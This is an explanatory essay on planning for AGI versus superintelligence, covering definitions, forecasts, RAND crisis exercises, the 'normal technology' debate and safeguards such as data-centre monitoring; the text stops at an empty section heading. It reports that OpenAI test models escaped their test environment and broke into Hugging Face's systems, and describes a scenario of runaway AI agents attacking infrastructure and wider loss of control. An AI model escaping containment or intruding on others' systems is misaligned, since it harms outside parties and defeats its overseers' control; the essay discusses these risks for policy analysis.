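# Planning for AGI or for Superintelligence: Timelines, Forecasts and Policy

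## What AGI and superintelligence mean for a planner

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people do. Superintelligence, also called artificial superintelligence (ASI), is AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Under some definitions, it must also exceed large organisations of people. Governments, research institutes and AI companies have begun to plan for AGI because many people who build AI expect it within a few years. Some of these planners stop at AGI and assume the world will still be recognisable afterwards, while others think such plans leave out a larger event, the arrival of superintelligence.

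A timeline is a forecast of when a given level of AI will arrive. People often give a single year, but probabilities for several dates are more useful. A ministry that hears "one chance in ten by 2028, one in two by 2035" can decide how much to spend on preparing for an early arrival, which it couldn't do if it heard only "2035". The AGI-to-ASI gap is the calendar time between the first AGI and the first superintelligence. Takeoff is the course and speed of AI progress during that gap, from about human level to far beyond it. An AGI-only plan takes AGI seriously but assumes that AI progress, or its effects, will level off soon after.

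Most arguments for a short gap between AGI and superintelligence rest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. Suppose the first doubling in AI's research ability takes a year, the next takes six months and the one after that three. If this pattern continued, an unlimited number of doublings would fit inside two years. This is called hyperbolic growth; in exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. But progress slows if each doubling needs more than twice the research effort of the one before, because doubled ability then cannot keep up. Real systems hit limits in any case, and Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) say in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, that nobody yet knows where those limits lie for AI research.

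### How high the bar for AGI stands

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, traces an early definition of AGI to a 1997 paper on nanotechnology and security by Mark Gubrud, which few AI researchers saw. Gubrud described systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, and that can take over essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recounts that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, arrived at the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. The researcher Ben Goertzel used it as the title of a book. Legg had meant a field of study, but in a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled that people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive. They were using the term for a kind of machine,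 though nobody had specified what the machine had to do.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Autonomy is part of this test, so a system that needs a person to check each step fails it, no matter how clever the steps are. The charter doesn't specify whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, or whether manual work is included. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans", which a system could satisfy before it had done any paid work.

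Researchers who survey AI experts usually ask about something stricter, "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task. Changing "most" to "every" can delay the date by years, because a single remaining weakness is enough to fail the test. Requiring that the economy also use the machines delays it much further. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites one large survey whose median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence and 2116 for the full automation of labour. A planner who quoted either date as "when experts expect AGI" could be wrong by 69 years.

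Legg's own bar is much lower. He defines "minimal AGI" as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. He reasons that a lower bar would include systems that fail at things we expect of anyone, while a higher one would exclude many people. His proposed test has two stages. The system first attempts perhaps thousands of tasks on which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. Then a team with full access to the system's internals gets a month or two to find any ordinary cognitive task it cannot do. If the team finds none, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes.

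He places "full AGI" above minimal AGI. It covers the whole range of human cognition, including rare feats such as developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets its threshold between the two, at the abilities of a well-educated individual, and calls this "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

These differences in definition explain much of the disagreement over dates. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that people whose timelines differ from his are often using another definition, and that in some cases he agrees with them about what will happen. But definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

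"Superintelligence" is an even vaguer term than "AGI". Legg has tried several times to define it and says that every attempt had some significant problem. His colleagues Genewein et al. set the bar very high, at a system that beats large, well-coordinated groups of human experts at virtually everything. A wide range of ability lies between that and a median human. One reader, commenting on the forum copy of *The Three AI Pills*, imagined AI going from the equivalent of a nation of people with IQs around 150 to a nation with IQs around 200, and asked whether to call the result ASI or just "AGI++". The name hardly matters for planning, since a jump of that size would upset most policies written for the less capable AI.

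### Where the idea of a second step came from

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for what he called an "intelligence explosion". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed any person at every intellectual activity could design a better machine than people can. That machine could then design an even better one.

Good's argument starts with a machine that already outdoes the cleverest human being at everything, which puts it well above most definitions of AGI. The argument does not establish how long it would take to get from a system of ordinary human ability to that machine. It also assumes that improvements do not become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them.

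Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, popularized the idea in 2014 with his book *Superintelligence*. He treated the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence, or "takeoff", as a problem in its own right and classified takeoffs by length: slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes, hours or days). The distinction was as much political as technical, because a slow takeoff would give institutions time to notice and adapt, while a fast one would leave people to rely on whatever they had already prepared.

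For some years the companies building AI talked mainly about AGI. OpenAI wrote it into its mission, and its later statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* called for a global conversation about how to govern such systems and how to share their benefits and access to them. By January 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written that the company was now aiming at "superintelligence in the true sense of the word", a line that *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) quotes at the start of its scenario of the coming years. That summer Meta put "superintelligence" in the name of a new AI division. Microsoft adopted the phrase "humanist superintelligence", which *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) discusses together with "shifting goalposts".

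The change of goal has been less orderly than that sequence suggests. According to Heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the new principles Altman published for OpenAI in 2026 put less emphasis on AGI than the 2018 charter did, and more on present questions of power. Yet the mission statement in OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* still names AGI and does not mention superintelligence.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told journalists on 3 September that he personally believed the company had reached AGI, and left users to judge whether its new model qualified (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Asked if this was a formal declaration, he said AGI no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*,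 concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. That may be too harsh, but a government that had written "when AGI is achieved" into a law would now have trouble saying whether the law had come into force.

### Three levels of belief

In *The Three AI Pills* (August 2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz sorts people into three levels by what they take seriously about AI. This method does not require agreeing on definitions first.

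At the first level, a person accepts that AI can do what it already does. Mowshowitz thinks most of the public has not got this far, because they tried a chatbot on trivial tasks and remember its mistakes. At the second level, AGI, a person expects AI to do most digital work most of the time, and expects this to bring job losses, faster growth, more dangerous misuse in hacking and biology, and a risk that power becomes concentrated in a few hands. At the third level, superintelligence, a person expects AI to do almost everything better than people can, within our natural lifetimes. Someone who loses a job to such a system and retrains will then lose the next job too, unless it specifically requires a human.

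As a quick test to separate the second level from the third, Mowshowitz looks at what people expect of daily life. People who stop at AGI expect it to stay much as it is now, in the sense that life in 1926 was not so different from life in 2026. He thinks they are wrong, but he calls the position coherent if its holders face what even AGI would do and write down what would change their minds. He says a sustained period of clearly diminishing returns in AI progress would change his own mind. He does not think it is reasonable at all to refuse the second level.

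Mowshowitz, who proposed these levels, holds the third view himself and calls a common reason for rejecting it "intelligence denialism", a loaded term. One reader pointed to a position that the levels omit, in which AI becomes superhuman at mathematics and programming, where machines can generate and check their own training data, but improves slowly at nearly everything else. A planner may also hold a view between two levels, such as giving superintelligence a one-in-four chance, which is a good basis for a plan.

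Still, the scheme shows where planners disagree. Mowshowitz estimates that most economists and most people in government have reached the first level at best. Planners who prepare for AGI are already ahead of their colleagues, and many have used up their credibility getting there. They still disagree about the third level, since many accept AGI as a basis for policy but not superintelligence.

### Where matters stand in December 2026

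The first level now covers a lot, and Genewein and colleagues list some of the year's results. AI proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down in finite time under an outside force. It translated the 500,000-line codebase of Bun, a tool for programmers, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could let an ordinary user take control of a machine.

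GPT-6 Astra, the model that prompted Brockman's remark, can work inside other software, for example to lay out a circuit board or build a 3D scene. Fried reported that it was the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it may be able to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. In July, OpenAI had disclosed that models it was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

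Whether any of this counts as AGI depends on the standard used, and the two best-known forecasters at Google DeepMind use different ones. Demis Hassabis, its chief executive, said in October that AGI was two to three years away, which points to 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports that Hassabis means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests a test that few physicists would pass: train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

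Legg's headline date is close to Hassabis's but is for something easier. In the podcast interview, from December 2025, Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. That put full AGI in the early 2030s. Hassabis uses the harder standard of full AGI and expected it sooner than Legg did, though he was speaking ten months later.

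Neither date is a forecast of what happens afterward. In a Davos conversation published by the World Economic Forum, Hassabis said that after AGI arrives "we would be in uncharted territory".

### What the dispute turns on

How much a plan made today should account for superintelligence depends first on how long after AGI it arrives. If the gap is twenty years, a government can write a plan for AGI alone now and have plenty of time to replace it. If the gap is one year, superintelligence will arrive while the government is still consulting on its rules for AGI.

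Many forecasts end at AGI, or a few years out, and don't cover what follows. The near future is arguably easier to predict, but even there the record is mixed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored predictions against the previous 18 months and found that most people, including experts, had expected slower progress than occurred. If forecasters miss at that range, a planner needs to know how much worse they do at ten or twenty years, and whether their short-range and long-range forecasts can both be true.

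The last question is whether planning for superintelligence rather than AGI changes any decision. Although Mowshowitz is certain about superintelligence, he thinks belief in AGI alone justifies nearly every policy under serious discussion in 2026, including safety testing, audits and the enforcement of export controls on chips. He thinks believing in superintelligence as well matters mainly for measures that require large sacrifices, such as an international pause in developing the most advanced AI.

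## The case for leaving superintelligence out of the plan

Two groups want to keep superintelligence out of the plan, for different reasons. AGI-only planners expect AGI within years and think it will give governments more than enough to do. The other group doubts that AGI marks a useful threshold and looks instead at how fast people and organisations put AI to use. Evidence against one position often doesn't count against the other, so a planner has to weigh them separately.

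### AGI as problem enough

People who plan only for AGI argue that it would give policymakers enough to deal with by itself. They expect job losses and new kinds of misuse to arrive within the same few years, while many laws still assume that a person makes each decision. Mowshowitz thinks these planners stop too soon, but he agrees that legal and regulatory systems are not ready for even that much change. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, went further in 2024. He expected years of disruption even if AI never improved again, because organisations had hardly begun to fit existing systems into their work.

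A backlog is a good reason to do the urgent work first, but if superintelligence follows soon after AGI, officials will have to deal with it before they have cleared the backlog.

Mollick's main objection is that talk of superintelligence discourages planning. He had noticed that organisations with planning horizons of ten years or more made no allowance for further AI progress, although they routinely planned for recessions and elections, and he partly blamed such talk. He argued that people who believe superintelligence will save or doom everyone have nothing useful to do, while sceptics dismiss the subject as marketing. "Who can plan for a machine god?" he asked. He thought that people choosing between planning for that and planning for nothing would always choose nothing.

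This argument is strong because it holds even if superintelligence is coming. A correct forecast is useless if everyone who hears it gives up. The usual contingency plan, which pairs each move by the adversary with a response, is also logically impossible to write against a far more capable strategist, because anyone who could predict exactly what that strategist would do would be just as capable.

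Still, a club player who cannot predict a grandmaster's moves can predict who will win, and can decide not to stake their savings on the game. Much of the preparation for superintelligence likewise does not require knowing what the finished system would do. A government can decide in advance who may build such a system, who has the authority to halt its training and how to guard it against theft. Mollick himself recommends scenario planning, in which an organisation tests its strategy against several futures instead of choosing an official one. He lists four scenarios: a plateau, linear growth, exponential growth and AGI. Superintelligence could be added as a fifth. His objection succeeds against a plan for superintelligence alone, but not against a plan that includes it as one case among several.

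AGI-only planners also argue that officials act on what they can picture, and that a minister can picture a blackout or a closed call centre but not a mind that outperforms whole institutions. Some support for this comes from the Federation of American Scientists' (2026) account of a January discussion on AGI and global risk. Participants thought definitions based on benchmark scores were a poor guide to strategic danger. They preferred to ask what systems could do, such as run on their own for long periods, shape a military outcome or automate large parts of research and development. Any official can picture that last capability, but it is also how AGI might lead to superintelligence. Describing AI by its capabilities therefore makes superintelligence easier to plan for, which weakens the case for leaving it out.

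### Rehearsing the day after AGI

RAND has done the most to help officials picture AGI. Its "Day After AGI" exercises put players in a crisis meeting at the White House and ask them what the president should do. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential* that RAND chose crises because they think the effects of AGI are so large, and their form so uncertain, that the US government probably won't deal with them mainly through laws passed in advance. They think policy will more likely grow out of incidents, which a government can at least rehearse.

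Each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players usually act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, while a facilitator plays the national security adviser. They receive a briefing, argue over the options and make recommendations. In a second turn, the crisis has advanced and usually worsened. Scenarios are set 12 to 18 months ahead, and the organisers tell players to assume that technology and geopolitics have not changed much by then. Note-takers record the arguments, and analysts compare several runs of the same scenario to find out which judgments the decisions depended on and which capabilities players wished they had. By October 2025, according to RAND's Rich Girven, the team had completed 52 runs across nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 player hours.

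In the "Robot Insurgency" scenario, which RAND ran four times from spring 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and utilities kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is behind it until a week later, when investigators trace it to uncontrolled AI agents spreading through computer systems worldwide. Players found that their best responses to different culprits were incompatible. If China had attacked, they wanted to mobilise against it in the Taiwan Strait, but if a runaway AI was responsible, they needed China's help within days to lock down networks. They therefore asked for a way to identify an attacker quickly. They also wanted the means to shut down selected machines instead of all of them, and a response plan written beforehand, which they said the United States did not have. Some measures seemed right whoever was responsible, such as hardening critical infrastructure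 and isolating possibly compromised data centres.

*Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten runs of another scenario, "Viral Uplift", with 119 participants. In it, someone accidentally releases a virus that an AI designed, a pandemic follows, and states and smaller groups race to acquire similar weapons. Participants gave the highest priority to biological surveillance and early warning.

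These exercises support the claim that AGI, or something short of it, would be enough to overload a government, but the evidence is limited. Of the 50 players in the four Robot Insurgency runs, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in a single run, and the other 33 were analysts. The exercises also recorded what informed people ask for in a two-hour meeting without testing whether those things would work.

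The AGI-only frame was harder to maintain in a third scenario, "Two Moonshots". Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the US government for support. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that, over six runs, players' recommendations depended on how long they thought they had to act and whether they thought the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead. Those who expected a lasting advantage favoured aggressive measures that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

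Both judgments are about what happens after AGI. A player will think a six-month lead is decisive if they expect AGI to improve itself quickly, and temporary if they expect a plateau. Although the exercise did not include superintelligence, the players could not agree on a response without taking a view on how far and how fast AI would advance next.

### Riding out the race

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published by RAND in April 2026, is meant to avoid that bet. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) worry that states could be driven into an all-out race by the belief that whichever of them first reaches AGI will gain an overwhelming and enduring advantage. Such a race could start a war whether or not the belief is true. They model their strategy on the developments that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry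 resilient enough to survive disruption and build the means to counter an opponent's AI-enabled weapons as they change. The aim is to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course that takes, and to keep long-term options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

Much of this would be worth having under almost any forecast. A power grid that can survive an AI-assisted attack is useful in 2028 even if AGI comes in 2045. But resilience is a good answer to a rival's advance only if there is time to respond. There was time in the Cold War because neither side could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. If superintelligence let one side disable the other's retaliatory forces, or stay well ahead of every countermeasure, resilience might only delay defeat.

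In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also published by RAND, Michael Mazarr explains why he thinks this unlikely. He expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different times in different fields, so that no country ever faces a rival with a complete advantage. His proposal resembles Rideout in centring on resilience, and adds a formal promise by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Unlike an AGI-only planner, he bases his proposal on a judgement about how superintelligence will arrive. He says a single profound threshold that made one side fear strategic defeat would undermine his view.

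The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also takes AGI as its reference point. Its *Superpowers and AGI* offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose geopolitical power and influence with AGI. The question is hard to confine to AGI because, as the Two Moonshots players discovered, the value of a lead depends on what the leader can build with it next.

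### Limits on what intelligence can achieve

People who plan only for AGI have to explain why the world would stay recognisable even if AI kept improving. They usually argue that limited intelligence is only one of the things that hold people back. The technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz quotes, describes a chasm between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and people like himself who don't.

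Dean W. Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, considers it settled that AI can make mathematical breakthroughs and escape a test environment. But when someone asked whether a superhumanly persuasive AI could get a high-speed railway built between San Francisco and Los Angeles in under ten years, for under $50 billion and with existing construction methods, he said no. He did not think it realistic that AI would reform California's environmental review law and then steer tens of billions of dollars cleanly through the state's government.

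The railway is a good example because engineers already know how to build one and the obstacle is permission. Mowshowitz answers that a sufficiently persuasive AI could get it built, though it would more or less take over the state government in the process. That assumes the AI would have the persuasive power that is in dispute. His stronger point is that critics often slide from "it would not be omnipotent" to "it would be a normal technology". An AI could be far from both, for example if it could never get the railway built but could still break into every computer in the state.

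Physical processes also limit how quickly intelligence can produce results. Mazarr argues that biology and strategic decision-making involve too many interacting causes, and too much chance, for great intelligence to yield proportionate gains. Even where it helps, someone has to validate the discovery or manufacture the product, which can take years. A reader quoted by Mowshowitz partly answers this by arguing that a lot of difficult work needs grinding labour more than genius, and that cheap intelligence would let people run many more experiments in parallel. That would speed up a search through ten thousand candidate materials, but not a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

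One of Mowshowitz's commenters gave the most careful version of the argument from limits. Intelligence might be like roundness, in that a ball can always be made rounder, but after a while nobody can tell the difference. The commenter did not know whether this was true or what evidence would settle it. Even if it is true, an argument Mowshowitz made earlier in the same essay still applies. An AI that combined the best abilities of many different people and ran in thousands of fast, cheap copies would outperform any human organisation without being cleverer than the cleverest human. Gains from speed and number would still be noticeable, although slow trials and building permits would limit them.

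So the argument from limits holds for railways, medicines and factories, where a planner can reasonably expect years of warning. It is much weaker for hacking, software and AI research, which are mostly digital. AI research still faces some delays, such as those from the supply of chips, and the length of the gap between AGI and ASI depends partly on how much they slow it.

### AI as normal technology

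The second group would say that this discussion begins in the wrong place. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out their alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word allows for enormous change. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, rather than as something like a separate species that decides its own future, and they think this needs neither drastic policy nor a technical breakthrough.

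Narayanan and Kapoor separate four stages that forecasts of AGI tend to combine. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products and applications. Adoption is the decision to use them, and diffusion is their spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limits, and the effects on society come at the end. A laboratory can therefore double its models' ability in a year while hospitals and courts change little. They expect transformative effects to take decades.

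"AI as Normal Technology" takes evidence from fields where mistakes can do serious harm. It cites a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts how individuals will behave, such as estimating the risk that a defendant will reoffend. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A tool that hospitals used to predict sepsis had looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. The paper also compares AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in hours by playing itself, with self-driving cars, which needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to be safe enough for public roads. By August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5 per cent of working hours.

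They regard superintelligence as "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They argue that intelligence has no single scale on which to place a mouse, a person and a machine, and that what matters is power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They suspect that people already perform many important tasks nearly as well as the randomness in the outcomes allows. They made two testable predictions: AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

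They say that planning further ahead is pointless, though not that progress will stop. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could have usefully prepared for an industrial world but not for computers. The comparison depends on their openly stated rejection of a fast takeoff. If generations separate one stage from the next, waiting does little harm. Their conclusion does not follow for anyone who gives even a modest probability to a short gap.

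### The reply that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, published a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor in 2025. Its members say that the two studied the most cautious users, when the boldest will determine how fast AI is adopted. Doctors started typing treatment plans into ChatGPT without needing a hospital board's approval, and one study found that 76 per cent of doctors had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that adoption among legal professionals had risen from 19 to 79 per cent in a year. The group calls AI "a profoundly abnormal technology" because it is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can fit it into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

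This reply is only partly convincing for the economy as a whole, because the figures measure how many people use AI, not how much work it does. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still sees the same patients in the same hospital. The reply is much more convincing for AI companies, which the AI Futures Project considers the most important adopters, followed by governments and armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know the technology better than anyone and start using each new model as soon as they have it. If AI speeds up AI research, it will do so at a few of these companies, and slow adoption in hospitals will not hold it back.

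Narayanan and Kapoor anticipated this. They hold that benefits and risks arise mainly when people deploy AI, so a burst of progress inside a laboratory matters less than it seems. An incident in July 2026 weakens that claim. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. The harm was limited, but it reached an outside company before the usual checks on deployment could apply.

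The AI Futures Project also has the better argument about a human ceiling. Chance does limit how well anyone can forecast an election, but there is no reason for that limit to be exactly the level of today's best forecasters. Fifty years ago an observer might have put it at the level of professional pundits, but trained amateurs and then teams with statistical tools went on to beat them. A planner should not rely on either of Narayanan and Kapoor's two predictions. The objection that intelligence has no single scale does not help them much either. The AI Futures Project answers that size has no single scale, yet a jumbo jet is still bigger than a person.

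The dispute over speed limits on AI progress is more evenly balanced. If AI took decades to learn to drive while teenagers take months, the reason may be that AI learns less from each example, which researchers can improve. That answers the driving case but not Narayanan and Kapoor's point about experiments on people and institutions, where society limits the number of trials for its own reasons.

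Narayanan and Kapoor also class catastrophic loss of control as a "speculative" risk, one whose probability may be zero. They would put effort into finding out, and they distrust the probabilities people attach to it. The AI Futures Project compares this view to that of some commentators in early March 2020, who thought a coronavirus pandemic too speculative to act on. The project's members admit that the example is hand-picked, and plenty of scares have come to nothing. But they are right that being very unsure whether something is dangerous is no reason to behave as if it were safe.

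The two sides disagree about control mostly because they have different stages of AI in mind, so both can be right. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on auditing, monitoring and defences outside the model, much as email filters stop fraud whoever wrote the message. The AI Futures Project accepts these methods for AI near the human level. Its members say the same methods would protect against a far more capable AI about as well as a good password protects against Mossad, Israel's intelligence service.

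### The restatement of November 2026

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the view on 10 November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced their new research organisation, STABL. They chart opinion by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously they take the bottlenecks in its way. They put many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics in one corner, among those who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. People in the opposite corner treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit around them. STABL aims for the corner where people take both AI's power and the bottlenecks seriously.

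Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts say superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and sceptics point out that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, but they think someone should now ask whether computer simulation or a better-designed regulator could make testing faster. This is better than simply citing bottlenecks as a reason for calm. But it also means we can depend less on bottlenecks to slow AI's effects, because a society that sets out to remove them will feel those effects sooner.

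The tone on AI progress has changed too. The 2025 essay said that recursive self-improvement might be possible, but treated it as a side issue. In the 2026 statement, the authors expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on the research agenda, to get early warning. They still doubt that recursive self-improvement is near. They see "a growing chasm" between tasks with easily checked answers, where AI has advanced rapidly, and open-ended ones. In their first tests, they asked AI agents to do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers outright.

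That finding fits with the year's computer-checked proofs, since proofs are among the easiest kinds of work to check. How much the finding matters depends on how long it holds, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve. An AI can also speed up researchers without being able to write a publishable paper alone. Still, these sceptics have said what result would count against their view and are testing for it, so they now take some account of the second step.

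### Talk of superintelligence as a distraction

A last argument is that talk of superintelligence can distort policy now. O'Shaughnessy (2023) made this case in *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank, as Britain prepared to host an AI safety summit. He feared that officials with limited time would neglect privacy, unreliable products and discrimination. The voluntary commitments that the White House had just negotiated with AI companies covered only models more powerful than those available at the time, so they hardly affected products already on sale. In Congress, Sam Altman had proposed licences for future systems while dismissing questions about copyright. O'Shaughnessy also warned that fear of superintelligence could justify costly measures, such as harsher limits on chip exports to China and licences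 that small developers could not afford.

Some of his premises are less convincing now. He gave self-driving vehicles as an example of massive investment that had yet to pay off; Kapoor and colleagues now cite public resistance to them "despite their being safer than humans". He also credited supposed AI discoveries to the scientists who had set up the problems. But his worry about attention does not depend on those premises, and writers at Tech Policy Press, an outlet on technology and democracy, revived it in autumn 2026.

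President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that frontier AI should be called "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win outright. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, argues that such metaphors misdirect public concern and derail policy. He has a point about this example, and believers in superintelligence should welcome it, because if the word covers the chatbots of 2026, officials have no name left for anything far beyond them.

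Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues go further in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change* (2026) and call the expectation of AGI baseless. They argue that nobody has a roadmap to it, and that if people do not know how to build machines cleverer than themselves, there is little reason to think the machines will work it out. They conclude that any rational estimate of the chance of catastrophe must be tiny. This does not follow, because the lack of a roadmap makes the outcome highly uncertain, as they say themselves, and high uncertainty does not justify a probability near zero. Their concern about energy is more solid. They expect AI's demand to reach 3 per cent of world energy consumption by 2030, with fossil fuels meeting most of the increase. But companies build data centres to develop and sell AI, so leaving superintelligence out of a government's plan would not close any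 of them.

These critics rely more on examples than on measurements to show that attention to superintelligence crowds out other work. Many of the policies for both also overlap. For example, a regulator that can inspect a company's most advanced model can also check the one it is selling.

O'Shaughnessy's remaining complaint has held up better. He expected treating AI as a national security issue to move decisions into closed meetings, away from civil-society groups and the people who bear the consequences. RAND's Robot Insurgency exercises resembled such meetings. Smith and colleagues invited officials from the defence, foreign, finance and commerce departments and from the intelligence agencies. They report that in two of the four runs, the players chose to discuss how the public would respond.

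## The case for planning through to superintelligence

People who want superintelligence in the plan agree with AGI-only planners that AGI may be only years away. They think the reasons for expecting AGI also point beyond it. Pieced together from several writers, their argument runs like this:

1. Human ability is not a natural ceiling for AI.
2. An AGI can do AI research.
3. AI therefore keeps improving after AGI, perhaps faster than before.
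4. The gravest effects of AI, and the hardest to undo, come after AGI.
5. Some safeguards against those effects take years to build.
6. Governments therefore need to plan those safeguards before AGI arrives.

### Testing the argument

Few critics argue that AI has a general ceiling at the human level. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, but they predict a ceiling only for certain tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion. Even if AIs never thought better than humans, they could still become faster and more numerous. In a July 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours (*AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project imagines a billion AIs, each about as good as a human researcher but thinking 100 times as fast.

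Almost by definition, an AGI can do AI research, since that is cognitive work. But an AI could do "most" cognitive work and still be poor at choosing what to investigate. Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents write open-ended research papers, and expert reviewers rejected them. Kokotajlo thinks the most likely remaining barrier is that AI needs far more data than people do to learn the same thing. He expects this to matter less in AI research, where companies can generate huge amounts of data. That is plausible for writing and testing code, because a computer can run thousands of trials overnight, but less so for judging which idea deserves a year's work, since each judgement may take a year to check.

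It is much safer to claim that progress will continue once AI can do research than to claim that it will speed up. On the day after AGI, companies would have the same researchers, chips and money as the day before, plus the AGI, so anyone who expects progress to stop needs to say why. Experts disagree more about a speed-up, according to *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, which sorts published opinion into three groups. One group expects the first country with superintelligence to dominate all others, and another expects people to lose control of superintelligence. Both tend to believe that automated research will make progress much faster. The third group expects AI to take over much of people's work while states and economies carry on, and usually expects slower progress.

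The case for early planning depends on whether safeguards take longer to build than the gap between AGI and ASI, so it can hold without a speed-up. If a safeguard takes eight years to build and the gap lasts five, officials have to start three years before AGI to have it ready by ASI.

Critics object most to the claim that the gravest effects come after AGI. Kokotajlo ranks five dangers, from least to most worrying: terrorists misusing AI, mass job loss, a third world war, extreme concentration of power, and loss of control over AI itself. The first two could arrive with AGI or before it, while the others get much worse as AI pulls further ahead of people. A government that acts late can still compensate unemployed people, but it might get no second chance to control an AI that can outmanoeuvre it. The ranking is imperfect, since an AI-designed pandemic could come before AGI and nobody could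 undo the deaths. Timothy B. Lee and Mazarr reject the claim as a whole because they expect superintelligence to be less powerful than the claim's supporters assume.

The evidence on how long safeguards take is more concrete. Scott Alexander, who contributed to the AI Futures Project's latest plan, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that equipment for monitoring what happens inside data centres is one to two years away. Alignment, the work of making AI pursue the aims its developers intend, could take much longer. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve it for superintelligence in ten years.

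However, some safeguards need no preparation. The United States and China could send inspectors into each other's data centres tomorrow to confirm by touch that the chips are cold and switched off. Kokotajlo gives this example himself, and adds that the shutdown would cut off every customer the data centres serve. With the right equipment already in place, a government could stop the training of new models and leave existing services running. Early work on this kind of safeguard therefore makes a later response less disruptive, and so more likely, though the response is possible without it.

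### The years between AGI and superintelligence

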